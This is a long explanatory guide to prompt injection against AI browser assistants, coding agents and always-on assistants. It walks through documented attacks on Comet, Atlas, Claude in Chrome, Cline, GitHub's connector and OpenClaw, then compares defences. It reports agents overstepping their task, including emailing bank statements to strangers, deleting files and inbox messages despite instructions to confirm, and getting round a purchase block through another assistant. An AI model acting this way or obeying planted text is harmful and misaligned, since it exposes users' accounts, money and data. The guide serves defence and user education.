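3. The mail site recognises the user's cookie and shows the messages.
4. The agent reads them and opens a web address that contains part of their text.

The hotel's code never accesses the mail page, so the browser has no violation to block. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* compares the result to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one site makes the browser send an unwanted request to another site where the user is signed in. Developers learned to make websites reject requests from other sites, but an agent's requests come from the site's own pages, where it clicks the same buttons as the user.

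### Worst cases inside signed-in accounts

Zenity's researchers presented attacks on five browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes most of the demonstrations in the table. The resignation letter comes from OpenAI's own testing, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

| Action | Worst case | Demonstration |
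|---|---|---|
| Reading mail and documents | Theft of everything in the account | Claude in Chrome sent out Gmail messages and shared the user's whole Google Drive |
| Writing in the user's name | Fraud against contacts, or a message that can't be unsent | ChatGPT Atlas sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts, and in another test sent a resignation letter |
| Buying | Goods go to the attacker at the user's expense | Atlas changed the delivery address on Amazon and got an order placed |
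| Transferring money | Loss of savings | None here, although The Decoder lists it as a possible consequence |
| Changing account settings | The user loses the account | Comet changed the password of a 1Password account |
| Opening a password manager | Loss of many accounts at once | Comet took passwords from a 1Password vault |
| Deleting data | Permanent loss of work | Gemini in Chrome deleted servers in an Amazon cloud account |

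The Amazon order shows how an assistant can get around a partial restriction. OpenAI had prevented Atlas, its browser, from clicking the final purchase button, so Atlas prompted Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order. A bank that requires the user to confirm each new payee in a separate phone app offers better protection, because the browser assistant can't use that app.

These were staged demonstrations, and Zenity has a commercial reason to publicise them. Some vendors issued patches, while others described the behaviour as intended. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic classed the findings on Claude in Chrome as "informative" and OpenAI acknowledged those on Atlas, but neither company had fixed the problems when Zenity published them. OpenAI had earlier updated Atlas to catch the resignation-letter attack and ask the user what to do.

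Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to a ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app lets users sign in to accounts, so the question of what a prompt injection could reach still applies, even if the particular attacks on Atlas no longer work.

### The Comet attacks on local files and 1Password

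Zenity published its first attacks on Comet in March 2026. It had become interested in Comet's access to passwords after Perplexity announced in September 2025 that it was partnering with 1Password, a password manager that stores logins in an encrypted vault.

Both attacks started with a calendar invitation. The visible part looked like an ordinary meeting, and the planted text was further down in the description. Once the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the attack needed no further clicks.

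In one version, Comet looked through folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and sent their contents out in web addresses. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that this took less than a minute and could have exposed tax records, private photos or exported passwords. Comet produced safety warnings only after the data had left the computer.

The attack on the password manager went further. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how Comet opened 1Password's website, where the user's 1Password extension signed it in automatically. Comet found an entry, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers' server in a web address. It then returned to the calendar and reported that the task was complete.

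In a longer version, Comet changed the 1Password account's own password. It also sent out the account's email address and Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires along with the password to sign in on a new device. This code is a strong defence against someone who has stolen only the password, but it didn't help here because Comet was already signed in to the account and could read the key.

The attack depended on several conditions:

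- The user asked Comet to deal with an invitation from a stranger.
- The 1Password extension was unlocked. In the setup that Zenity Labs tested, it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default.
- Automatic sign-in to 1Password's website was on, which was also the default.
- For the complete takeover, the 1Password account had no second factor.

Even a second factor would not have stopped Comet from sending out individual entries while the vault was open.

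1Password treats the attack as a general risk of AI browsing and denies that it broke the product's security. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, point out that the extension can fill or access only one item at a time and can't export a whole vault. That limits what an attacker can steal through the extension, but an attacker who has taken over the account can sign in and read everything.

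Zenity Labs reported the 1Password attack to both companies in November 2025. 1Password added new settings by 30 January 2026, and Perplexity introduced its own measures by 13 February. Users have to switch on some of the most useful of these protections themselves.

| Protection | What it does | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's block on local files | Stops Comet from opening files on the computer | Yes |
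| Comet's list of blocked sites | Keeps the agent off any site the user adds, such as 1Password's | No |
| Turning off 1Password's automatic sign-in | Stops an unlocked extension from opening the web vault | No |
| 1Password's confirmation before filling logins | Makes the user approve each use of a password | No |
| A second factor on the 1Password account | Stops an attacker from signing in with stolen details | No, the user has to set it up |

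Blocking 1Password's website in Comet would have prevented the vault attack. Zenity Labs considers this the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it works whatever the planted text contains. Perplexity also improved its detection of planted instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often, but these depend on the agent or the user noticing the problem.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity found a way around the first version of the block on local files, which led to a second fix in February 2026. In August, Notebookcheck reported that Zenity had got around it twice. The block therefore doesn't guarantee that sensitive files on the same computer are safe.

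1Password has since introduced a different arrangement for Claude. The agent asks for access, the user approves it in 1Password's desktop app, and the app fills in the login. According to 1Password, the password never enters the model's context. However, the agent still ends up in a signed-in account, where planted text could influence what it does next.

### Hostile extensions as another way in

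The attacker in the threat model so far can only write text that the agent will read. Two findings from 2026 involved a stronger attacker, who already had a hostile extension running in the victim's browser and used it to command the assistant without relying on planted text.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude in Chrome. Claude in Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person, so another extension with access to the claude.ai website could start certain tasks by faking one. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

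Anthropic had already limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks in May, after the security company LayerX showed that an extension could write its own instructions for Claude. An attacker using Manifold's method could therefore choose a task but not write a new one. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold showed that it could trigger a task, but did not demonstrate a complete theft of someone's mail.

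Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the vulnerable code still there. There was no patch as of 14 July.

The other finding, from Forever Security, covered five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant accepts commands from a trusted web page belonging to its maker. The researchers' extension took over that page and sent its own commands. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use, so a careful user could have installed it without suspicion.

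| Product | Could control the agent | Could read local files | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Google fixed it in January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Bounty of $7,000, no public vulnerability record |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | No | Microsoft fixed it on 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | Bounty of $900, no public vulnerability record |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | Bounty of $600, no public vulnerability record |

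In Chrome, the extension could also switch on the camera and microphone. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* describes a test in which Comet summarised the five latest emails in an account and sent the summary to another address.

The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, which have public vulnerability records and fixed versions that a user can check. The other three findings rest on Forever Security's own account, including the bounties it says it received. Nobody has reported real attacks using this method.

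A model that resists planted instructions offers little protection against a hostile extension, because the extension sends its command through a channel the assistant trusts. Manifold's attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user chose.

An extension that can read every website could steal mail without an assistant. An assistant adds the most risk when the extension has narrower permissions. For example, an extension with access only to claude.ai might reach Gmail through Claude, and one that can only change web pages might reach files on the computer through Comet.

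Users can reduce this risk by removing extensions they don't use, keeping the browser up to date and leaving "Act without asking" off. In *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Arntz suggests disabling Claude in Chrome on computers used for sensitive mail or business accounts until Anthropic has a fuller fix.

### Signed-in use, signed-out use and a separate profile

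None of these precautions changes which accounts the assistant can use if the user stays signed in everywhere. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises users to remove any access the agent doesn't need. OpenAI recommends using an agent in signed-out mode when possible. If a product has no such mode, using it in a browser window with no accounts signed in has much the same effect.

A separate browser profile is a compromise for tasks that need an account. The user can create one for the assistant and sign in only to the accounts it needs. Each profile has its own bookmarks, history and cookies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, so signing in to a shop in one profile doesn't sign the user in to it in another.

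| What the assistant can reach | Everyday profile, signed in | Signed out of websites | Separate profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, documents, shops and banks | Every account that is signed in | None | Only the accounts the user opens there |
| Password manager | Yes, if it is unlocked | No, if it is locked or absent | No, if the user leaves it out |
| Public web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Details in the user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
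| The assistant's own memory and connectors | Yes, if they are on | Yes, if they are on | Yes, if they are on |
| Files on the computer | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |

The last three rows are easy to forget. Signing out of websites doesn't usually sign the user out of the assistant, so the assistant can still reach any mailbox connected to it. A new profile doesn't block access to the computer's files either, so it wouldn't have stopped Comet from reading them.

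A separate profile can also become less isolated. If the user signs in to an airline with the "Sign in with Google" button, the profile may then be signed in to Google, including Gmail. Turning on synchronisation can copy saved passwords and extensions from the everyday profile. It is safer to give the airline account its own password and leave synchronisation off.

Suppose a user wants to book a flight from Manchester to Lisbon, and the assistant reads a travel page with planted text on it.

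In the everyday profile, the assistant can compare fares, buy the ticket with a saved card and put the flight in the calendar. It can also open the user's mail, documents and shopping accounts, so an attacker could use a flight search to steal something unrelated to travel.

If the assistant is signed out, it can compare fares, and the user can book the ticket in another window. The attacker could still learn the travel dates from the request or have the assistant recommend a fake booking site. The user can avoid the fake site by typing the airline's address instead of following the assistant's link.

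In a separate browser profile, the user signs in only to the airline. The assistant can choose the flight and fill in the passenger's details, but planted text could make it buy the wrong ticket, spend air miles or disclose passport details saved in the account. If the account has no saved card and the user enters the payment details after checking the booking, the assistant can't charge a ticket to the card by itself. The confirmation goes to a mailbox that the assistant can't open.

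## Coding agents and assistants that run commands on your computer

A separate browser profile limits which accounts an assistant can open, but gives little protection if the assistant can also run commands. Commands are text instructions to the operating system, for example to copy a file, start a program or download something. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cline use them to install software and test their work. Some personal assistants also run commands, for tasks unrelated to programming.

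### Why a command can do almost anything the user can

An operating system normally gives a command the same rights as the person whose account runs it. Unless something restricts the agent, it can therefore:

- read, change or delete any file the user can open;
- use passwords and keys that other programs have saved;
- contact almost any address on the internet;
- install software that keeps running after the session ends.

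An agent that can run commands on your computer already has most of the permissions that connectors ask for separately. As with a browser assistant, it may be able to reach your mailbox even if you refuse to add a mail connector. If a mail program on the computer is signed in, a command may be able to search old messages or send new ones through it.

Changing system files usually requires an administrator's password, and some computers ask the user before a program opens certain folders or saved passwords. A sandbox can restrict commands much further.

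*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that an agent inherits from the environment it runs in. Goel tested an agent based on GPT-5.1 that had a shell and simpler tools for reading and writing files. Without protections, the agent followed instructions planted in a project's files in nine of ten runs. When the environment contained secret keys, it accessed them in all ten runs.

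Ten runs in one artificial set-up are weak evidence of how often a finished product would fail. But Goel also found a problem that required no attacker. In four runs out of ten, the agent used the shell for a job that needed only the file tools. Users who grant command access "just in case" should therefore expect the agent to use it, even for tasks that don't need it.

### What is on a developer's computer

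Programmers tend to keep many keys and tokens on their computers so that their tools can sign in without asking for a password each time. The table lists common examples.

| On the computer | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| SSH keys, which sign the user in to other computers | Enter servers, and often change projects stored on a code-hosting site |
| Cloud keys, which control rented computers and storage | Read or delete stored data, and run up a large bill |
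| Access tokens for a code-hosting site | Copy private projects and publish changes in the user's name |
| Publishing tokens for a software registry | Send a malicious update to everyone who uses the software |
| Keys for AI services | Use the services at the owner's expense |
| Browser data | Perhaps enter accounts that are signed in, without needing a password |
| Other people's code and test data | Expose the secrets of an employer, a client or the client's customers |
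| Personal documents | Commit fraud or blackmail |

Many programs save keys in standard places, so an attacker can guess where to look without knowing anything about the user. A key may also unlock something the user never meant to connect to the agent. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a website's code may be thinking only of the folder that contains it, while a cloud key elsewhere on the computer gives access to the company's customer database.

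Code folders can contain secrets too. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* says private projects hold, for example, API keys, customer data in test files and confidential business documents. Docker sells tools for running software in isolation, but most programmers will recognise these examples.

People who don't write software have fewer keys to lose, but an agent that runs commands can still reach their browser data and personal documents.

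### Where strangers can write in a software project

Few programmers write everything in a project themselves, so a coding agent reads a lot of other people's text.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, which are bug reports and requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When it looks for problems to fix |
| Pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When it reviews a proposed change |
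| Documentation | The project's authors and anyone whose edits they accept | When it learns how to install or use the software |
| Dependencies, which are packages the project relies on | The authors of each package | When it installs or updates them |
| Configuration and instruction files | Whoever supplied the project | Often at the start of a session |
| Tool descriptions | The maker of the connector | Before the user types anything |
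| Command output and error messages | The program or service that answers the command | When it chooses its next step |

Dependencies pose a different risk from the other entries because installing a package can immediately run its author's code, which the model may never see. An attacker who gets the agent to install a malicious package doesn't need to make it do anything else. Even a model that recognised all malicious text could still install such a package if its description looked harmless.

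Tool descriptions can change after the user has approved a connector. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports on a PromptArmor study of 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. In six weeks, 931 of them changed, and their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24 and gained its first four that could destroy data. Most of these changes were probably ordinary product updates, but they soon make a user's original review out of date.

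Software flaws can create further entry points. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) describes one in a program that Cline's command-line version uses. Any website the user visited in their ordinary browser could connect to the program, read the agent's chat messages and send prompts of its own, even if the agent never opened the site.

### From a public issue to private repositories

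*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) shows how an issue could expose private work through GitHub's official MCP connector. The researchers used a test account with a public repository (the stored files and history of a project) for a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. They posted an issue containing planted text on the public repository, then asked Claude Opus 4, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues.

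The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, private project names and plan to move to South America. The user was fictional, so the leak exposed no real person's information.

The agent didn't need to run commands on the computer, because one GitHub connection gave it access to both the public and private repositories. GitHub lets users limit a token to selected repositories. With a separate token for each public project, the agent working on the game would have had nothing private to publish.

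Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session and sells software that can enforce this. It also points out that GitHub could not fix the problem on its servers alone. Each request came from an agent that the user had authorised, and the connector worked as designed.

By default, Claude Desktop asks for permission before each tool call, which would have given the user several chances to stop the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead. Newer models also resist planted instructions in code much better than Opus 4 did, so the demonstration is better evidence of what a broad token exposes than of how likely the attack is to work today.

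### How the Cline compromise reached other users

The Cline case began with a researcher's warning and ended with an unknown person releasing an unauthorised version of the software. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, published his account under his online name, adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*. The company's own account comes from Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*. They agree on how an attack could have worked:

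1. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a Claude agent to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone with an account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands.
2. Planted text in an issue's title could make the agent install a package controlled by an attacker. The package would then run the attacker's program.
3. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the automated system that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker's program could replace files there.
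4. The build system would load the altered files that night. It held the tokens for publishing Cline, so the attacker could steal them.

Khan tested the second step in a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. Goel calls the later steps "privilege amplification", meaning that an agent with limited permissions influences another system with greater ones. Someone who checked only the issue-sorting agent's permissions would have missed the publishing tokens.

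Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to contact Cline, but the company acted only after he made the flaw public on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version, so the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after it appeared. But it remained available for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (Briefly, 2026) gives StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, and reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in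 OpenClaw installations.

The theft of the token and the unauthorised release are well established, but it isn't certain that the thief used prompt injection. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly builds around the beginning of February. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

Opinions also differ on how harmful the release was. Rizwan calls the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and says the attacker accessed no user data. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as malicious code. "Malicious" seems fairer, since the release put a powerful assistant on people's computers without their consent. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

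The people who installed version 2.3.0 had no control over how Cline ran its own agent. Users can reduce their exposure by delaying updates for a few days, although this also delays urgent security fixes. Software publishers have a further responsibility, because a stolen publishing token puts every user at risk. It is safest to keep such tokens away from any agent that reads strangers' issues.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

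In December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro reported that planted text had come from Alibaba Cloud, whose service he was using. His agent was querying his cloud account through the company's official command-line tool, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). After about an hour of normal use, some queries returned a long block of English text that contained a request for information from the agent.

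The requests in the text covered the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the user's code. They also covered the code repository's address and the agent's task, instructions and list of tools. None of this was necessary to answer the queries. The requests didn't include passwords, but an agent's task and instructions could reveal confidential work.

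Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. The company promised to take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

That explanation doesn't explain why the developer also received the text after a single request. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese news report, the response depended on the exact text identifying his version of the tool, and changing the version number brought back normal answers. However, these tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

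The developer didn't send the requested information. There is no evidence that any other agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

The incident also shows why error messages are a good place for planted text. Agents read them to find out what went wrong, and some tools now have error messages designed for agents. Alibaba Cloud's documentation describes an "AI Mode" that states the cause of a failure and the next step. The developer's version of the tool was too old to have this mode, so the mode didn't cause the incident. But an agent that routinely follows suggested next steps may also follow one that asks for private information.

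### Assistants that are always on

A coding agent usually works on one project while its user is at the computer. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant created by Peter Steinberger, can run in the background all day. It can run commands and also has access to email, chat apps and stored memory, so a stranger's message can reach an agent that already has all the access an attacker needs.

The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026) reports that dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools within a few weeks, and that retirees queued at events to have OpenClaw installed. Some users said their agents had given strangers personal information or company finances. The article doesn't establish how this happened, so these are not confirmed prompt injections.

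Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes a test with a clearer cause. A journalist installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and gave it fake documents and a throwaway Gmail account. Every five minutes, the assistant checked for unread email and summarised it. The journalist then sent it three kinds of request from an address it didn't know:

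- The first asked for bank details. The assistant searched the documents folder, chose a fake bank statement and emailed it to him.
- Another asked it to delete the documents folder, which it did.
- The last led it to download and run a script, which filled the computer with unwanted files.

The assistant's regular task was only to read and summarise. Nobody had told it which document to choose or how to send a reply, but it worked out how to use a program on the computer that could send Gmail messages.

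The results depended heavily on the model. The journalist first chose a small version of Qwen3 that ran on his own gaming PC, and it never objected. GPT-4o-mini also sent the bank information and ran commands. GPT-5-Nano looked through the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two Gemini Flash models refused to delete files or run scripts without confirmation but did search for the financial documents. The journalist reached a usage limit before he could find out whether they would send the documents.

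All of these were cheap or small models. Irarrázaval's assistant, which ran on a much stronger one, kept its secret through more than 6,000 emails. But an assistant that checks the inbox every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so its owner has a good reason to choose a cheap model. A local model keeps documents on the user's own equipment, but in this test it was among the easiest to manipulate.

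TechRadar's *Alibaba reveals OpenClaw app* reports that Microsoft researchers advise against running OpenClaw on personal or work devices. Someone who still wants to try it could reasonably do what the journalist did and use a spare computer with no personal files and a new email account, which leaves an attacker little to steal.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, tested attacks on OpenClaw more systematically. They took 131 skills, which are add-ons that let the assistant do particular jobs, from its public registry. They chose skills that could cause serious harm if misused, including 22 for sending messages, 18 for handling money, 20 for exporting data and 16 for working with files or running commands.

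In each test, the assistant began with a harmless request and used a tool. The researchers planted an instruction in the tool's result to make the assistant call a specific one of the 131 skills next. The attack succeeded if the assistant called that skill. The researchers used fake secrets and an isolated environment, so no real accounts were at risk.

The table gives the success rates for the strongest of five types of attack. One defence put markers around outside text, and the other surrounded the prompt with protective instructions.

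| Model | No defence | Markers | Protective instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |

Even the weakest attack succeeded 34.2% to 46.0% of the time without a defence. Both defences helped, but neither would be adequate for an assistant that can move money.

All three models date from 2024, so the rates are probably much higher than they would be for an assistant using one of today's best models. Wang and colleagues also don't say how many times they ran each test. Their results are most relevant to people who run OpenClaw on an old or small model and rely on a few lines of security instructions to protect it.

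### How a planted note can act in a later session

The researchers also tested OpenClaw's memory, with 40 cases for each kind of attack. Without defences, attackers changed a chosen item in long-term memory in 60.4% to 71.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The better defence reduced this to between 17.3% and 20.4%. But the attackers in these tests could write to the assistant directly, as its user would, which a stranger normally can't do.

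A stranger can send an email instead, as in the MemGhost attack. The Next Web reports a test in which such emails got past normal spam filters.

An agent that can run commands can also save injected instructions outside its memory feature, either in the instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session or in any document the user is likely to ask about later. Turning off the memory feature doesn't affect these files.

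Suppose a user tries to keep risky abilities apart by working in two sessions:

1. On Monday, the agent reads public documentation and edits a project. It has no access to keys or private data. Planted text on a web page leads it to add a line to the project's instruction file.
2. On Thursday, a new session starts with an empty context window. The agent has cloud keys and internet access, but the user asks it to read only the project's own files.
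3. The agent loads the instruction file, follows the planted line and sends out a key.

Each session appears to satisfy the Rule of Two when counted separately. On Monday, the agent had untrusted input and could change files, but it had no access to private data. On Thursday, it had access to private data and an outbound channel, and the user believed that all its input was trustworthy. The file carried the missing property, untrusted input, from Monday's session into Thursday's.

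In a threat model, any file that an agent edited while reading outside content should count as untrusted until someone has checked it. Programmers can check these edits fairly easily with version control, which records every change to a project's files. They should look especially carefully at changes to instruction files, settings and scripts. Someone who keeps ordinary notes in a folder has no such record unless the notes app provides one.

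A planted program can be harder to find. If the agent installs software or schedules a command to run every night, the program can keep running after the user removes the agent, because it no longer depends on a model.

### Third-party skills

Installing a skill is more like installing software than reading a web page. The agent treats the skill's text as guidance on how to work, and some skills include programs the agent can run. A dishonest author could therefore influence every task that uses the skill.

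A skill can create risks even when its author is honest. Snyk's *aliyun-cli* (2026) gives a high risk rating to a third-party skill for managing Alibaba Cloud accounts. The skill's examples put access keys and a password directly into commands and settings. An agent that follows these examples may leave real keys in the context window, logs or command history, where planted text could later lead it to them.

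Many skills are short text files and are worth reading before you install them. Requests for passwords, downloads from unfamiliar addresses and instructions unrelated to the advertised job are good reasons to reject a skill. Reading the text is not a complete check if the skill downloads more material when it runs or its author can update it automatically.

### Losses that a backup can and can't undo

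Luo, a consultant in Shanghai, lost dozens of documents with no attacker involved. He told The Wire China that he asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for using OpenClaw, to organise his files into two folders, and it permanently erased many of them, including reports for clients. A recent backup would have made this only an inconvenience, but backups don't help when files have been leaked to a stranger.

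| Loss | What the user can restore | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered files | Earlier copies from a backup | Work done since the last backup |
| A leaked key | Security, by cancelling and replacing the key | Anything the thief copied or did first |
| Leaked private code or client data | Nothing, although a public copy can come down | The disclosure |
| A malicious software release | A safe version for future downloads | Harm to people who installed the bad one |
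| A hidden program | A clean computer, by reinstalling the system | Theft that took place while it was running |

The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. A command can erase an attached backup drive as easily as the original folder, and a synchronisation service may copy a deletion to every device. A disconnected drive avoids both problems. An online backup can also work if it keeps old versions and the agent can't sign in to delete them.

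Cancelling a leaked key also requires care. Cline mistakenly relied on a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one. The company now tests whether the old credential still works. An individual can do the same by trying to sign in with the old key after replacing it. If the agent may have installed a hidden program, the user should replace the keys from a different device so that the program can't read the new ones.

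## What each protection limits, and what it leaves possible

Backups and replacement keys repair damage after an attack. Of the protections that act earlier, some make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and others remove an ability, so the agent can't use it whatever the model outputs.

### Lowering the odds or removing an ability

Training makes a prompt injection less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses in the Atlas browser so that the company could fix them before criminals used them. Filters that scan incoming text for planted instructions also lower the risk, but according to OpenAI they usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a filter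 given only an email can't determine whether the user promised the sender a list of customers.

A user's written instructions to the agent also make unwanted actions less likely without reliably preventing them, although they look like rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

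*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules matched a control built into Claude Code, but human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. Some rules have no equivalent control. For example, a permission setting can block a particular file or command, but it can't detect a secret in text.

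To judge a protection, suppose that planted text has completely deceived the model, and ask what the agent could still do.

| Protection | What it acts on | What a fully deceived agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training, filters and written instructions | The chance of obedience | Anything its tools allow |
| Narrower permissions | Access and actions | Misuse the tools that remain |
| Separate accounts | Private data | Leak or damage what is in the separate account |
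| Separate sessions | The combination of properties | Give false answers, or pass planted text to the next session |
| Approval prompts | Actions | Anything the user approves |
| Sandbox | Files and network addresses | Damage the files inside, or leak them through a permitted address |
| Spending limit | The size of a loss | Spend up to the limit |
| Backup | The permanence of a loss | Leak data |
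| Lockdown Mode | Outbound channels | Give false answers, or use a channel that is still open |
| Data-flow tracking | Where labelled data may go | Cause harm that breaks no rule about data |

### Narrower permissions and separate accounts

Some research systems work out which tools the user's request needs and block the rest before the agent sees any outside content. Geambasu and colleagues apply this to an example in which the agent is asked to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended. Planted text could no longer make the agent transfer money or delete files, because booking a room requires neither, but it could still make the agent book the wrong property. The restriction may also block a tool the task turns out to need. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the dates, for example, the agent can't open it.

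Users can do much the same themselves by switching off unneeded connectors before they start a task. Geambasu and colleagues propose a more restrictive design, which is not available as a product. The mail app would show a booking button beside a recommendation, and the user would decide whether to click it. A prompt injection could then at worst make the model put the button in the wrong place or fill in the wrong details.

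Narrow permissions limit an agent only if it can't widen them. An agent that operates a phone's screen may encounter the phone's permission requests and answer them itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested instructions telling such agents to check whether the task really needed each permission. The instructions helped in some cases, but not reliably across models and tasks. It is safer for the user to answer these requests.

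A separate email account limits a leak to whatever that account contains. This limit no longer holds if the user makes it the recovery address for another account or has sign-in codes sent there.

### Splitting a task between sessions

A session may need all three properties even if no single step does. Suppose a user wants to know whether their car insurer's renewal price is competitive. The agent needs the mailbox to find the price and the web to compare it, but not at the same time.

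1. In the first session, the agent can read mail but has no outbound channel. It finds the renewal notice and reports the price and level of cover.
2. The user checks both against the notice and types them into a new session.
3. In that session, the agent can browse the web but has no access to the mailbox or to saved memories. It looks for better offers.

If planted text deceives the agent in the first session, the user may get a wrong price, which the check should catch. In the second session, an attacker could learn what the user typed and recommend a bad insurer, but neither attack exposes the mailbox.

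Reopening an old chat doesn't count as a new session, because the old text comes back with it.

Some tasks don't divide this way. An agent that answers customers' complaints has to read strangers' mail, look up orders and write replies, and each reply depends on what it has just read. Such tasks need the supervision that *Agents Rule of Two* requires.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

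Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, since most prompts concern safe commands.

In an experiment described in the newer article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

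The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval prompts with an automated check. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time.

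Participants' answers depended heavily on the action. Only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels and 35% let the agent read bank transactions, while 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved, which may be one reason these participants did better than Anthropic's testers.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the extra actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the extra actions. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Participants felt in control under all the arrangements, so feeling in control is poor evidence of protection.

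Yan's study had no attacker. Some of the extra actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance, might have been welcome, and nobody risked real money. A planted instruction could be easier to refuse if it looks out of place, or harder if an attacker disguises it as part of the task.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent. The 303 participants did realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Although 75.3% felt confident about noticing AI risks, only 8.6% noticed the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

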